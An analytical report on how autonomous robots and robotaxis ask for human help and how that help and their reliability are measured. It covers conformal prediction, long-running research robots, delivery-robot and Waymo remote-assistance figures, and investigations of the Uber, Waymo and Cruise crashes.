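| Throw away the apple core | Compost 0.84, landfill 0.11 | Acts | Asks |

The method works because a new instruction of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking, from above all nine examples to below them all. In eight of those places, the correct action scores at least 0.35 and survives the cut. This holds however unreliable the model's confidence is, but a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. In an office kitchen task, Ren and colleagues found that a robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67 per cent of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. KnowNo met its target with both models, which have long since been superseded.

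Nine examples are too few in practice because an unlucky set could give a threshold that is much too high. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the calculation so that the target would hold for 99 per cent of such sets.

| Test on a real robot | Target | Chose correctly | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
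| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

Without help, the robots completed 38 per cent of the sorting tasks and 51 per cent of the kitchen tasks. The sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of its trials, so somebody had to stay close by. The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than the target because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not the arm's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also depends on the person giving the right answer.

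The target is an average over all cases, including those in which a person helped. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33 out of 100 cases. The target allows 15 failures in 100, and all 15 could be among those 33, so the robot may be right less than 85 per cent of the time when it does not ask for help.

### When deployment stops resembling the examples

Conformal prediction assumes that the robot's new tasks come from the same mix of situations as the calibration examples. If engineers calibrate a robot in an office with clearly labelled bins and then send it to a home where the compost goes into an old paint tub, the model may assign high confidence to the wrong container, and the threshold will not make the robot ask for help.

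Later researchers have used the same method to detect failures while a robot is moving. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement, so there is no list of options to compare. A monitor instead calculates a failure score as the robot works and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets this threshold from successful runs, so that the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run stays below a chosen limit. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold in much the same way for a two-armed robot, using the highest smoothed score in each run.

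These limits apply only to false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them, so engineers have to measure separately how many real failures it catches.

The guarantee also weakens over a long deployment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states it only for conditions that have not changed since calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* acknowledges that parts wear, sensors drift, and the surroundings and the operators' behaviour change. These changes are more likely the longer a robot runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) tackles the problem for vision-language-action models by training a monitor on the model's internal activity and testing it in conditions that differ from those used for calibration.

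*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how engineers can also make the threshold more cautious to allow for a moderate change in conditions. In the simplest version, if new conditions could shift the probability of any event by up to 10 percentage points, a robot that has to succeed 80 per cent of the time should be calibrated for 90 per cent. In the example above, the threshold drops from 0.35 to 0.10 and the robot starts to ask about the apple core. But engineers have to estimate the size of the change in advance, which is hard for a building where the robot has never worked. Recalibrating on site may be easier, since Ren and colleagues took between one and a half and four hours to label their examples.

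### Museum guides and early field robots

According to Burgard, Rhino guided visitors for 47 hours over six days in an early public trial, covering 18.6 kilometres and meeting 99.75 per cent of 2,400 requests. It depended on staff to change its batteries, and five of the six requests it missed came during scheduled changes. It also had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. One happened because Rhino had misjudged its position. The others came from obstacles missing from its hand-made map and from hardware faults, which usually occurred because staff had changed the batteries too late.

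Some visitors blocked Rhino's way for long periods or tried to push it towards a staircase. Rhino sounded a horn when someone stood in front of it, and people repeatedly stepped in its way to hear it. Its successor, Minerva, followed soon afterwards. Kunze and colleagues class both trials as lasting days rather than months.

Robots outdoors broke down more often. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot, used for search and rescue or by the military. On average the robots ran for between 6 and 20 hours before something failed. In one of the studies, 35 failures occurred in 32 days. What this costs depends on how long repairs take:

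availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

If each repair takes four hours, a robot that fails every 20 hours is available 83 per cent of the time, and one that fails every 6 hours is available 60 per cent. Carlson (2004) found in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that crews could repair two-thirds of the failures in one group of studies on the spot. In another study, 94 per cent of failures stopped the robot's work until someone repaired it.

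Physical failures most often came from the control system and the effectors, the parts a robot uses to move or handle things. Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were also common problems, which is another reason not to rely on a remote operator.

Hardware still causes most of the trouble in the much newer records that Thierauf and Scheutz analysed. These cover about 450 of Sentry's dives up to 2024, or roughly 5,400 hours and 12,000 kilometres. The researchers had two language models classify the dive reports and settled disagreements by hand. The models agreed on only 68 per cent of the detailed classifications, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the finer categories. Sentry also works in the deep sea, which is harder on a machine than an office floor.

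### CoBots and STRANDS

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots routinely asked people for help. They had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press lift buttons. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues report in *CoBots* that four of the robots drove more than 1,000 kilometres through office buildings in three years.

Rosenthal and Veloso argue in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* that a robot should go and find someone when nobody is at the lift to help. Suppose the robot would wait ten minutes on average for someone to pass, and there is an occupied office two minutes away. Fetching someone from the office takes four minutes, so the robot saves six. But the person loses at least four minutes walking to the lift and back, and a robot that counts only its own time will ignore that.

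The STRANDS team wanted long runs more than long distances. Their robots could recharge themselves, which the CoBots could not. Hawes and colleagues compare the two projects:

| | CoBots | STRANDS |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1,280 hours | 104 days |
| Distance | 1,006 km | 116 km |
| Separate runs | 3,199 | 43 |
| Average run | About 24 minutes | 58 hours |

The CoBots covered almost nine times the distance in about half the time, because STRANDS also counted the time its robots spent charging. The STRANDS figure therefore measures how long the whole system stayed usable, and much less of that time was spent driving.

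One STRANDS robot worked in a care home in Vienna, where it guided visitors, gave residents information and accompanied walking therapy. Another patrolled an office building in Tewkesbury, England, and checked, among other things, whether fire doors were open.

| | Care 2014 | Security 2014 | Care 2015 | Security 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (km) | 27.9 | 20.6 | 23.4 | 44.3 |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
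| Runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Longest run | 7 days | 7 days | 15 days | 28 days |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

The average run lengthened from about 28 hours in 2014 to about nine days in 2015. Most of the 2014 failures came from programs that crashed or locked up, which the team fixed with the restarts and checks described above. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of other hardware or software faults, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. Hawes and colleagues believed this was the longest run by an indoor robot with several kinds of task. Kunze and colleagues report that the longest run by an earlier robot, from the company Willow Garage, was 13 days.

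People nevertheless helped the robots throughout these runs. A run ended only if the robot could not recover or an expert had to step in unasked, so a push from a passer-by did not count against it. Hawes and colleagues list the recovery attempts in 2015:

| Problem | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 325 | 177 |
| No path found | 1,700 | 707 |
| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 16 |

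When something pressed the bumper, a safety switch cut the motors, and the robot had to ask someone to push it clear. The 177 successes average almost three per day of operation, so even the longest-running robots of their time needed people's help daily. In the care home, some of the people nearby were residents with severe dementia, whom a robot cannot rely on to push it.

The table also shows that sending more power to the motors rarely freed a robot from a carpet. In the office building, the successful recoveries clustered near doors and desks, where space was tight.

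The robots could also learn from long runs. The care robot recorded when and where people used its touch screen and planned its day accordingly. Daily use went up over the trial, but Hawes and colleagues had no second robot for comparison, so people may just have been getting used to the care robot.

### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Engineers had largely designed the navigation software on all these robots by hand. Robots that run on learned policies can do a much wider range of jobs, such as clearing a table, but researchers often test them one short task at a time. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), a thesis on learned robots for homes and workplaces, describes robots as often limited to impressive demonstrations in controlled environments, and treats running for hours, days or weeks without "babysitting" as a goal still to reach. A wheeled robot can cut its motors and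 stand still, but a two-legged humanoid may fall over if it does the same, so it needs a safer way to stop.

A robot with a high success rate per task may still need frequent help. Suppose an office robot attempts 80 tasks a day and succeeds at 95 per cent of them. It fails four times a day, and if someone has to spend ten minutes rescuing it each time, that takes 40 minutes. The chance of a full day without a rescue is 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. To need only one rescue a week, the robot would have to succeed at 99.8 per cent of its tasks.

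This calculation treats failures as independent, but in practice one failure often causes others. If the robot drops a cup in front of the cupboard, every later task that involves the cupboard may fail too. In a test with resets, a researcher picks up the cup before the next task begins.

In *Robots That Last*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to resets for this reason. In a typical evaluation, people set up the scene, let the robot try a task, record the result and reset the scene. The published success rate leaves out this work, along with any charging, repairs and rescues between attempts. Recovering from a failure also does not improve a robot's score. Suppose a second office robot succeeds at only 90 per cent of tasks at the first attempt but corrects three-quarters of its failures without help. It would need two rescues a day, compared with four for the first robot, but would rank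 lower in a test that stops at the first failure.

He and colleagues propose judging a robot by its value over the whole deployment:

value = useful work − a × human minutes − b × downtime − c × repeated failures − d × wear

The weights a, b, c and d set how much each cost matters. Because a developer could choose weights that flatter its own robot, they prefer to publish the parts separately:

- **Human help:** the number of interventions and the minutes they took, with corrections, rescues, resets and teaching listed separately.
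- **Downtime:** the share of scheduled hours in which the robot was unavailable, by cause.
- **Recovery:** the time from detecting a fault to resuming work, and how often the same fault came back.
- **Outdated memory:** failures caused by old information, such as looking for a cup where it was last week.
- **Upkeep:** energy, wear and maintenance for each unit of useful work.

A robot could improve most of these figures by refusing difficult jobs, so He and colleagues also want developers to report how much of the available work the robot took on.

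The older trials were fairly open by these standards. The STRANDS figures include downtime and the number of requests for help, but not how long people spent answering them. Rhino's battery changes would count as human help, but they lowered its 99.75 per cent success rate only when they made the robot miss a request.

He and colleagues also outline a 72-hour test in a mock flat or office, with new difficulties every 12 hours:

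| Hours | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | First tasks, mild clutter, first decision about charging |
| 12–24 | People repeat their routines, so the robot can start to anticipate them |
| 24–36 | Someone moves objects, changes the lighting and blocks a route |
| 36–48 | People no longer want something that the robot had learned to do unprompted |
| 48–60 | Supplies run out and a sensor becomes unreliable |
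| 60–72 | Tasks overlap and the robot can call for only a few rescues |

*Robots That Last* is a position paper, and He and colleagues have not run the test. They accept that short tests with resets remain the best way to compare methods quickly, and that long trials could favour wealthy laboratories, so they suggest doing most of the work in simulations that keep running without resets. They also concede that the extra effort of long trials would be unnecessary if rankings from short tests reliably predicted which robots needed little help over a long deployment.

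Three days is also short for finding rare faults. The STRANDS robots of 2015 had a run-ending failure about once every nine days. If such failures come at random, an equally reliable robot would have about a 70% chance of completing a 72-hour test without one.

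## Records from commercial fleets

Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery platform, has about 20 pavement robots in Seoul that together drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously. The four CoBots at Carnegie Mellon took three years to cover 1,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives this much meets situations that a research trial would miss, but its owner decides what to count, which denominator to use and which results to publish.

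### What 99.2 per cent leaves out

Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, started the service in February 2025 with four robots carrying groceries from one of its stores in the Gangnam district. According to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, the robots now work 14 hours a day, up to about 2.5 kilometres from the store, and cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention. The rest comes to

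assisted distance = 7,000 × 0.8 / 99.2 ≈ 56 kilometres a month

for the whole fleet, or just under 2 kilometres a day. By coincidence, 56 kilometres is also the monthly distance that the robots drove themselves at launch.

The headline of Lee's article presents the share of distance as a share of trips, which is a different claim. Suppose every trip is 2 kilometres long. If a person steers the robot for 16 metres of each trip, 99.2 per cent of the distance is autonomous, but no trip is fully autonomous. If a person instead steers it for the whole of one trip in 125, 99.2 per cent of both the distance and the trips are autonomous. The first pattern would be more worrying, because 16 metres is roughly the width of a road, and crossing the road is the most dangerous part of the trip.

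The share of distance covered with human assistance also does not measure time. If a robot waits at a kerb for three minutes until someone approves its crossing, the delivery takes three minutes longer, but the assisted distance does not increase.

Rojas (2026) claims in the headline of *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that remote staff still steer Baemin's robots through every crosswalk. This is unlikely, because the remaining 0.8 per cent of a 2-kilometre trip is 16 metres, enough for one crossing at most. Staff could be approving crossings without steering, which would not count as assisted distance, but nothing in Lee's account suggests this. Woowa Brothers told Lee that operators receive specific tasks only when a robot needs help.

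The figure will become less informative if the robots start to work indoors, because a robot that gets stuck in a lift has hardly moved, and even frequent failures there would barely lower the share of distance. Customers now collect their orders on the ground floor, but Woowa Brothers plans to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul next year, according to *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026). Kim Byung-oh, who heads the company's robotics laboratory, said in an interview that the robots can already use lifts and shared entrance doors (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). He expects it to be harder to get builders and other companies to cooperate and to decide what residents should pay.

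### Twenty robots for one supervisor

Woowa Brothers also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. The number of robots each operator oversees has risen from two or three to more than 20. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026) reports that this number had passed ten by April.

The fan-out formula, N / I + 1, predicts a smaller rise. A fan-out of two or three means that neglect time, N, is once or twice as long as interaction time, I. If the robots now run eight times as long between interventions, and each intervention takes as long as before, the prediction is as follows:

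| | Two robots at launch | Three robots at launch |
|---|---|---|
| N / I at launch | 1 | 2 |
| N / I now | 8 | 16 |
| Predicted fan-out now | 9 | 17 |

Even these predictions are probably too high, because neglect time is measured in minutes rather than deliveries. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the time from dispatch to collection fell by 17 per cent. With one-eighth as many interventions per delivery and shorter deliveries, a robot runs about 6.6 times as long between interventions, rather than eight times, which lowers the predicted fan-out to between 8 and 14.

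Shorter interventions could close the gap. With eight times the neglect time, operators who started with three robots would need interventions 16 per cent shorter to reach a fan-out of 20, and those who started with two would need them 58 per cent shorter. Both reductions are possible, especially with a better interface, but Lee gives no figures for how long interventions take.

More likely, "two or three" never measured fan-out. 변 reports that at launch, operators had to keep watching their robots on a screen. That takes up a person's whole attention even if the robots rarely need help, so a change of working method could raise the number of robots per operator without any change in the robots.

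The growth of the service supports this explanation. Monthly autonomous distance has risen more than a hundredfold, while the average distance per order has risen by only 17 per cent, so the number of deliveries has almost certainly grown far more than eightfold. Operators are therefore probably handling more interventions in total than at launch, yet one person can now cover the whole fleet. That would not be possible if interventions had been the limit at launch.

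Most of the 20 robots are also standing still at any given moment. Twenty robots working 14 hours a day provide 8,400 robot-hours in a 30-day month, so 7,000 kilometres is an average of less than 1 kilometre an hour per robot. If a robot averages 5 kilometres an hour while it moves (an assumed figure), about three or four of the 20 are moving at once. The others are presumably waiting for orders, customers or a gap in the traffic. Overseeing this fleet is therefore much easier for an operator than overseeing 20 moving robots.

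The company has more than 20 robots but no more than a few dozen, so the figure does not show how many one operator could handle in a larger fleet. It also does not show how long a robot waits when two need help at the same time.

### Serve and Starship

Serve Robotics (2026) reports that an average of 792 of its robots, including indoor ones, made deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026. The fleet was available for 9,809 hours a day, or about 12 hours for each active robot. The company has deployed more than 2,000 robots since 2021, so well over half of that number were not making deliveries on a typical day. Some may have been in storage, under repair or permanently retired.

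Neither measure counts interventions, and according to btw.media, there is no public remote-assistance rate for Serve's deliveries. The rate matters a great deal to the company's finances. Its fleet services earned $2.3 million in the quarter, or about $2.60 for each hour that a robot was available. If a supervisor costs $20 an hour (an invented figure) and oversees eight robots, supervision costs $2.50 per robot-hour, nearly all of that revenue. With 20 robots per supervisor, the cost falls to $1. Serve's total cost of revenue for the quarter was $12 million, far more than its fleet services earned.

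In December 2026 the company announced its Shared-Space Foundation Model, a learned navigation policy that uses cameras and laser scanners and replaces hand-written rules. Rojas, whose account of the announcement is secondhand, reports that early use of the model cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50 per cent in difficult, crowded places.

A cut of a third in interventions could mean a fall from three per delivery to two, or from 0.3 to 0.2. It could also be measured per mile or per hour, which would affect supervisors differently. Suppose a robot travelled through a crowd at 2 miles an hour and needed three interventions a mile, or six an hour. If it now needs two a mile but travels at 3 miles an hour, it still needs six an hour. Customers would get their food sooner, but each supervisor could look after no more robots than before. The 50 per cent increase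 in speed applies only to crowded places, so supervisors would probably gain something elsewhere.

The word "intervention" can also cover very different amounts of work. Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, who heads safety at the company, describes how it handles trouble:

- If a robot finds that it cannot get through, it flags the problem and a remote supervisor gives it guidance.
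- If it detects an impact, a supervisor reviews the event and may pass it to an incident team.
- The incident team decides whether somebody has to fetch the robot. Staff look for the root cause before the robot goes back to work.

A fleet could halve its interventions by eliminating those that require only a few seconds of advice, without reducing the number of retrievals. Staff might still spend most of the time they previously spent on interventions, because each retrieval takes far longer.

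Starship reportedly has made more than 10 million deliveries and runs more than 3,000 robots in about 300 areas of eight countries. In Finland, robots make one in five grocery deliveries. These figures are strong evidence that the service is useful and that people keep ordering from it, but they don't show how many deliveries failed. If Starship completed 99 per cent of the deliveries it attempted, about 100,000 failed, and if it completed 99.9 per cent, about 10,000 did. The figures also don't show whether the robots asked for help once per delivery or once per thousand.

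### Seventy agents for 3,000 robotaxis

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The company published the figure in response to suspicions that people drive its cars remotely. Waymo says its agents advise but do not drive. The ratio supports this claim, since one agent could hardly steer 43 cars.

As with Baemin, not all the cars are moving at once. The fleet was driving a little over 4 million miles a week. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour, that is about 200,000 hours of driving, compared with 11,760 hours of work by the agents. Averaged over the week, that is about one agent for every 17 moving cars.

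Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help, but its staffing sets an upper limit on how much help they can receive:

agent time per ride = 70 × 168 hours / 400,000 rides ≈ 106 seconds

If every agent were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, agents could handle at most three or four requests per ride. The true figure is lower because a company that wants to answer quickly must keep some agents free. If agents were busy a third of the time, they would handle about one request per ride. The 70 agents also include the team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, which leaves less time for ordinary requests.

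These figures are compatible with both one request per ride and one per hundred rides, so they leave open how often the cars need help. The calculation does rule out constant supervision, because on average a Waymo car can have an agent's attention for at most 6 per cent of its driving time.

### The senator's inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None would disclose how often its staff help the cars, but most gave some information about delay, which his office published. The table shows one-way delays in milliseconds, with a dash where the office gives no figure.

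| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

These numbers are only partly comparable, because Waymo reported medians while the office asked for averages, and a "worst case" depends on how long a company kept measuring. Motional's two figures are the most informative because they give the delay in each direction separately. Its assistants see the road as it was 0.3 seconds ago, but their answers reach the vehicle almost at once.

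The senator's office treats the range of delays as evidence of serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance. The usual delays are probably a minor problem for assistance. Waymo's agents abroad receive information a tenth of a second later than those in the United States, and agents in both places need several seconds to look at a scene and understand it. Delay matters most for Tesla, because its remote staff can drive the car, but Tesla gave no figure for its delays.

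The senator's office also objects to Waymo's use of staff abroad. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The office has a stronger case here than on delay, because a person advising a car about a school bus or an unusual road marking needs to know the rules where the car is driving. But a licence is only a rough test of whether someone knows them, and Waymo could test its agents on American traffic law directly.

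The refusal to disclose how often cars need help is harder to justify. The companies could argue that a single rate would mislead the public, since a cautious car that requests help before doing anything unusual would look worse than a reckless one that never does. They could address that problem by publishing more detail, such as requests per thousand miles for moving and stationary cars separately, how long the cars waited, and how often they rejected the advice. With those figures, an outsider could tell a car that requests help as a precaution from one that cannot manage without it.

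### Injuries and independence

Waymo also compares its crashes with those of human drivers, and has reported far fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars. The method is simple in outline. The company divides the number of crashes with a reported injury by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver on board. It then sets the result against a rate for human drivers in the same areas:

reduction = 1 − robotaxi injury crashes per mile / human injury crashes per mile

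If robotaxis had one injury crash per million miles and human drivers had four, the reduction would be 75 per cent.

The human crash rate is hard to estimate because drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, whereas robotaxis record all of theirs. Analysts therefore usually adjust the human rate upwards. If they adjust it too far and the true rate is three, the reduction in the example falls to 67 per cent.

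Crash comparisons also depend on which roads the robotaxis use. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles on quiet streets and six on busy ones, and drive the same distance on each, so their average is four. If robotaxis do four-fifths of their driving on quiet streets, a fair benchmark for them is 2.8. A robotaxi rate of one injury crash per million miles would then be a reduction of 64 per cent. Analysts can correct for this by weighting the human rate by where the robotaxis drive, but the correction depends on accurate records for each area.

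Averages for human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. These averages are the right comparison for estimating how many injuries robotaxis could prevent if they replaced average drivers, but they are less suitable if robotaxis mostly replace sober professional taxi drivers.

None of these objections would easily turn a large advantage into a disadvantage, but they matter more for deaths, which are much rarer. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles of driving. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet as dangerous as average traffic would be involved in a death about every 20 weeks. Even with no deaths, the fleet would have to drive around 240 million miles, or 60 weeks at that pace, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower than average.

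Injury rates also don't measure how well a car drives without human help. A car that stops and asks for help whenever it is unsure may injure very few people but need help all day. Running without help doesn't make a car safe either, since a car that never asks for help may eventually hit someone.

The crash record reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. Suppose a car asks for help at 1,000 confusing junctions, and in ten of those cases the remote assistant prevents an injury that the car would have caused alone. Those ten injuries will not appear in the injury rate, so the rate cannot predict how safe the car would be during a power cut or a surge in demand, when the assistant may respond too late.

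Waymo's published record covers injuries in detail but omits how often its vehicles need human help. Woowa Brothers' December announcement, as Lee reports it, gives the change in interventions but no figures for collisions or injuries. Judging either fleet requires both kinds of figures for the same period and the same roads.

### What the rules require

American, European and Korean rules all deal more fully with the vehicle than with the people who help it.

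Senator Markey's office found that no US federal standard governs remote assistance for robotaxis. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but the order does not cover requests for help that end without a crash. Markey has asked the regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants and is preparing legislation, according to Axios.

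States and cities set most of the rules for pavement robots. Streeter says Serve works with a city's departments to agree on standards and reporting before it launches there. Such agreements can suit local conditions, but they may also produce figures that can't be compared between cities.

The European Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles go further. They limit what a remote operator may do and also require manufacturers to report safety-relevant incidents after a vehicle enters service, but they do not cover pavement robots.

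South Korea certifies outdoor robots and limits their speed by weight (전, 2026, *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*). A robot over 100 kilograms may travel at up to 10 kilometres an hour, and a lighter one at up to 15. Baemin's latest robot is about 8 per cent lighter than the previous model, which brought it under the 100-kilogram threshold.

The energy of a collision depends on weight and on the square of speed:

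new energy / old energy = 0.92 × (15 / 10)² ≈ 2.1

At its permitted top speed, the lighter robot therefore has about twice as much kinetic energy as the heavier one could have. Its body is foam instead of hard plastic, which may soften an impact, and it does not have to travel at top speed near people. Higher speed also lowered fan-out in Olsen and Wood's mazes, so Baemin's operators may find 20 of the new model harder to look after than 20 of the old one.

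## Investigations of crashes and breakdowns

Investigators reconstruct crashes and breakdowns second by second from video, sensor logs and interviews to find out why, for example, one car kept driving towards a woman it had detected and another stopped in the middle of a junction. Crash rates and staffing ratios cannot explain such events. The failures fall into four broad groups: failures to recognise what is there, to predict what someone will do, to determine the robot's own state, and to get help.

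Some of these accounts are more independent than others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents but can only recommend changes, whereas the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can bring about a recall. A recall report comes from the company that made the faulty product. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects an NTSB inquiry to take 12 to 24 months, so the agency's accounts of the Waymo incidents of January 2026 contain only preliminary facts.

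### A pedestrian whom the software kept relabelling

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report found that the car's radar had detected her from more than 100 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched labels several times. Whenever the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and began a new forecast. It assumed that an unknown object with no history would stay still and that a vehicle would usually follow its lane.

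Whenever the software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, it in effect used a static model, although she was walking across the road. A constant-velocity model that kept her past positions would have predicted her path correctly however the software classified her.

Even a correct label might not have helped, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. Goal inference has the same weakness when the robot's list of possible goals omits the person's real goal.

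The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to stop the car braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking at her phone and braked only after the collision.

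The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber for poor safety management and weak oversight of its drivers. Uber suspended its road tests. It later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay.

### A child hidden behind a queue of cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had been hidden from view. It had very little time to predict her movements, whereas the car in Tempe had more than five seconds to predict those of a person it could see. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five cars queuing at a stop sign near a primary school at about 8.30 in the morning. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and ran across the road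 through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

She had left her family's car by its right rear door, on the far side from the Waymo car, and run out behind a large SUV. The Waymo car probably could not detect her until she emerged. Before then, no model of her goals or attention could have forecast her path, because the software was not yet tracking her.

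The software could still have predicted that a child might appear. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists the clues: it was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The regulator is therefore investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for the location, including whether it kept to the speed limits. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in the queue at the stop sign. The difference may matter because people often get out of double-parked cars, and a driver might expect this less from cars in a queue.

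Waymo said soon after the crash that its car had slowed from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before it touched the girl, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The NTSB has not published an impact speed. If Waymo's figures are right, they also show how much a lower speed would have helped. Under steady braking, the distance needed is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds:

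from 17 to 6 miles per hour: 17² − 6² = 253

from 15 to 0 miles per hour: 15² − 0² = 225

A car that saw the girl at the same distance and braked equally hard from 15 miles per hour would therefore have stopped just short of her. The crash happened in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, a distance the car would have covered in 1.6 seconds at 17 miles per hour. The car may have reacted very well to the girl and still have been going too fast for a street where a child could run out.

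The car stopped almost immediately after the collision. A remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is examining this response too, because an earlier robotaxi had made things much worse after a crash.

### A car that misread its own collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it drove to the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour and injuring her seriously.

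Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate the crash. Their January 2024 report concluded that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, a common way to reach a minimal risk condition. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software had stopped tracking her.

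This was mainly a failure to detect the robot's own state. A person who had seen the woman land in front of the car would have known she might be under it. The software had lost track of her, and her disappearance did not make it keep the car still.

California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

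Cruise's early accounts to officials left out the dragging. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. This is a reason to be cautious when the only detailed account of an incident comes from the operator.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived close together that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

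The cars could recognise an unlit traffic light and had a rule for passing it, but too little help was available, as queueing theory predicts when one event affects a whole fleet. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars and had not adapted them to the larger fleet.

Waymo does not say how many requests its cars made or how long they waited. If all 7,000 passes had each required a 30-second answer, the work would have totalled 58 hours, which 70 agents (the staffing Waymo reported two months later) could finish in 50 minutes. That is little work for a whole day, so the requests must have come in a short burst, taken much longer than 30 seconds each, or included many from cars that never completed a pass.

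In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor management of the queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, an agent who answers A first wastes time, because A still cannot move. Agents would need to see the whole jam and free the cars in the right order. Smith also raised the possibility that the phone network had failed or that the cars had rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's later explanation points to the backlog but does not rule out that either of these contributed.

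Smith also argues that the jams cast doubt on Waymo's Level 4 label. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without help. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 may be more accurate. He wants the SAE standard to set basic requirements for a minimal risk condition, so that companies cannot satisfy it by having cars stop wherever they happen to be.

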